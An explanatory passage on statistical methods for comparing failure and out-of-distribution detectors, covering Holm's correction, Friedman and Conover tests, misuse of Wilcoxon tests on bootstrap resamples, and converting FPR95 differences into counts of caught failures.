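Comparing every pair of 13 detectors takes 78 tests. If all the detectors were equally good, about four of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Holm's method limits the chance of one or more such false positives to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests (here 0.05/78), the next with 0.05/77, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the differences before that point count as significant.

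*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports paired bootstrap results for a new detector on nine datasets: clear gains on five, no clear difference on three and a clear loss on one. Reporting the ties and the loss is good practice, but one of the gains has p = 0.046 and would not be significant under Holm's method. Even if the other five clear results all passed first, its p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125.

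Correcting for multiple tests makes a small number of runs even less adequate. With 78 pairs of detectors, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00064, and a two-sided Wilcoxon test needs at least 12 paired results to get that low. Comparing each detector only with MSP, which is often the comparison a paper needs, would reduce the 78 tests to 12.

When results come from many datasets, the Friedman test first asks whether the detectors differ at all. It ranks them within each dataset, which avoids averaging scores on different scales. *MARS* (2026) gives the statistic for *k* detectors on *N* datasets:

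Friedman statistic = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × (sum of squared average ranks − *k*(*k* + 1)² / 4)

Take three detectors on six datasets:

| Dataset | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2.83 |

The statistic is 7.0 (p = 0.03), so the detectors probably differ. Pairwise tests can then show which ones differ. The threshold for Conover's test here is a gap of 0.91 between average ranks, so it distinguishes C from both A and B but not A from B. The threshold for the older Nemenyi test is 1.35, so it distinguishes only A from C. *MARS* notes that the Nemenyi test often misses real differences when there are few datasets.

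Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the Friedman and Conover tests to find the groups of winners in their OOD benchmark. They linked two detectors if Conover's test found no significant difference between them, then looked for groups in which every member was linked to every other. A top group contains the detector with the best average rank. In the example, it consists of A and B. This is a better summary than a single winner, but the detectors in the group may still differ in ways that the data were too limited to show, and the group would be larger with less data.

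Their top groups are probably too small, because they ran Conover's test at the 5% level for each pair without correcting for multiple comparisons. When they later applied Holm's method, every top group kept its members, but some of the excluded detectors could no longer be ruled out. Likewise, in the example, the p-value of 0.034 for B against C is above Holm's limit of 0.025, so the difference is no longer significant. They also counted AURC and AUGRC on the same data as separate sets of ranks. Because the two measures are closely related, this is almost like entering each dataset twice. Duplicating the six datasets above would double the Friedman statistic to 14 and lower the p-value from 0.03 to 0.001 without adding any evidence.

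### P-values from bootstrap resamples

Traub and colleagues tested whether their rankings by AURC and AUGRC depended on which images happened to be in the test set. They drew 500 bootstrap samples of the test images, averaged each detector's result over the training runs, and compared every pair of detectors with a one-sided Wilcoxon test across the 500 samples, with Holm's correction. They found most of the differences significant and concluded that the rankings were stable.

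The Wilcoxon test assumes that its pairs are independent observations, but all 500 resamples are drawn from the same test images. Drawing 5,000 or 50,000 would keep lowering the p-value without adding any evidence. Suppose the observed difference between two detectors is a tenth of its standard error, far too small to be meaningful. The detector with the better observed score will win in about 54% of the resamples. An evaluator using an ordinary paired bootstrap would call this a tie because the other detector wins in 46%, but a Wilcoxon test on the same 500 resamples gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

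Any observed difference larger than about 0.075 standard errors would be significant at the 5% level, and two equally good detectors will differ by more than that on about 94% of test sets. Holm's correction would lower this only to about 88%, even at its strictest threshold for all 156 one-sided comparisons among 13 detectors.

Such a p-value therefore shows only that 500 resamples were enough to determine which detector does better on average across resamples of *this* test set, not that the same detector would do better on another test set. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction for bootstrapped comparisons in general. Treating the resamples as independent observations produces a great many false positives, while using their distribution directly is valid.

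Traub and colleagues' proof that AURC can get worse when accuracy or ranking improves does not depend on these tests, and neither do the changes of rank on the original test sets. But the tests do not rule out ties among the reordered detectors. Traub and colleagues noticed that a detector could be "significantly" better than its neighbour and still have a worse average rank, and they advise against choosing a detector from the ranking alone. It would have been more informative to report the share of resamples in which one detector beats the other for each close pair.

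### How many failures a difference is worth

A clear difference can still be too small to matter. For detectors on the same classifier, an evaluator can convert a difference in FPR95 into failures:

Extra failures caught per 10,000 predictions = 10,000 × error rate × difference in FPR95

Both detectors reject 5% of correct predictions, so the extra failures come at no cost in correct ones. B's advantage of 1.6 points is worth very different amounts on different classifiers:

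| Accuracy | Failures per 10,000 | Extra failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 1.6 |
| 94% | 600 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 32 |

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the published AURC and excess AURC imply an error rate of about 8.8%. At that rate, ConfidNet's 4.1-point advantage means 36 more failures caught per 10,000 predictions, with an interval from 17 to 55 for new seeds. Corbière and colleagues say that the full version of ConfidNet doubles the computation because it needs a second network. Whether catching 36 more failures justifies that depends on the application, and a reader can judge this more easily from the number of failures than from a p-value. An evaluator should decide on the smallest worthwhile difference before running the comparison, since almost any difference becomes statistically significant on a large enough test set.

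The conversion also helps interpret results that are not significant. On the handwritten digits, the small convolutional network makes only about 90 mistakes in 10,000, so the interval of 0.2 ± 1.7 points is equivalent to anything from about one more failure missed to about two more caught. The choice between MSP and ConfidNet hardly matters for those test images, whichever is truly better.

A wide interval that includes zero does not show that two systems are equally good. Jiang and colleagues compared language models with a program that matches a patient's findings to disease profiles, and counted how often each ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first. Three configurations of large language models were between 3.1 and 9.8 percentage points behind the program, and the intervals for all three differences included zero. A true gap of 9.8 points is still possible, and it would mean 980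 fewer correct first diagnoses in 10,000 cases.
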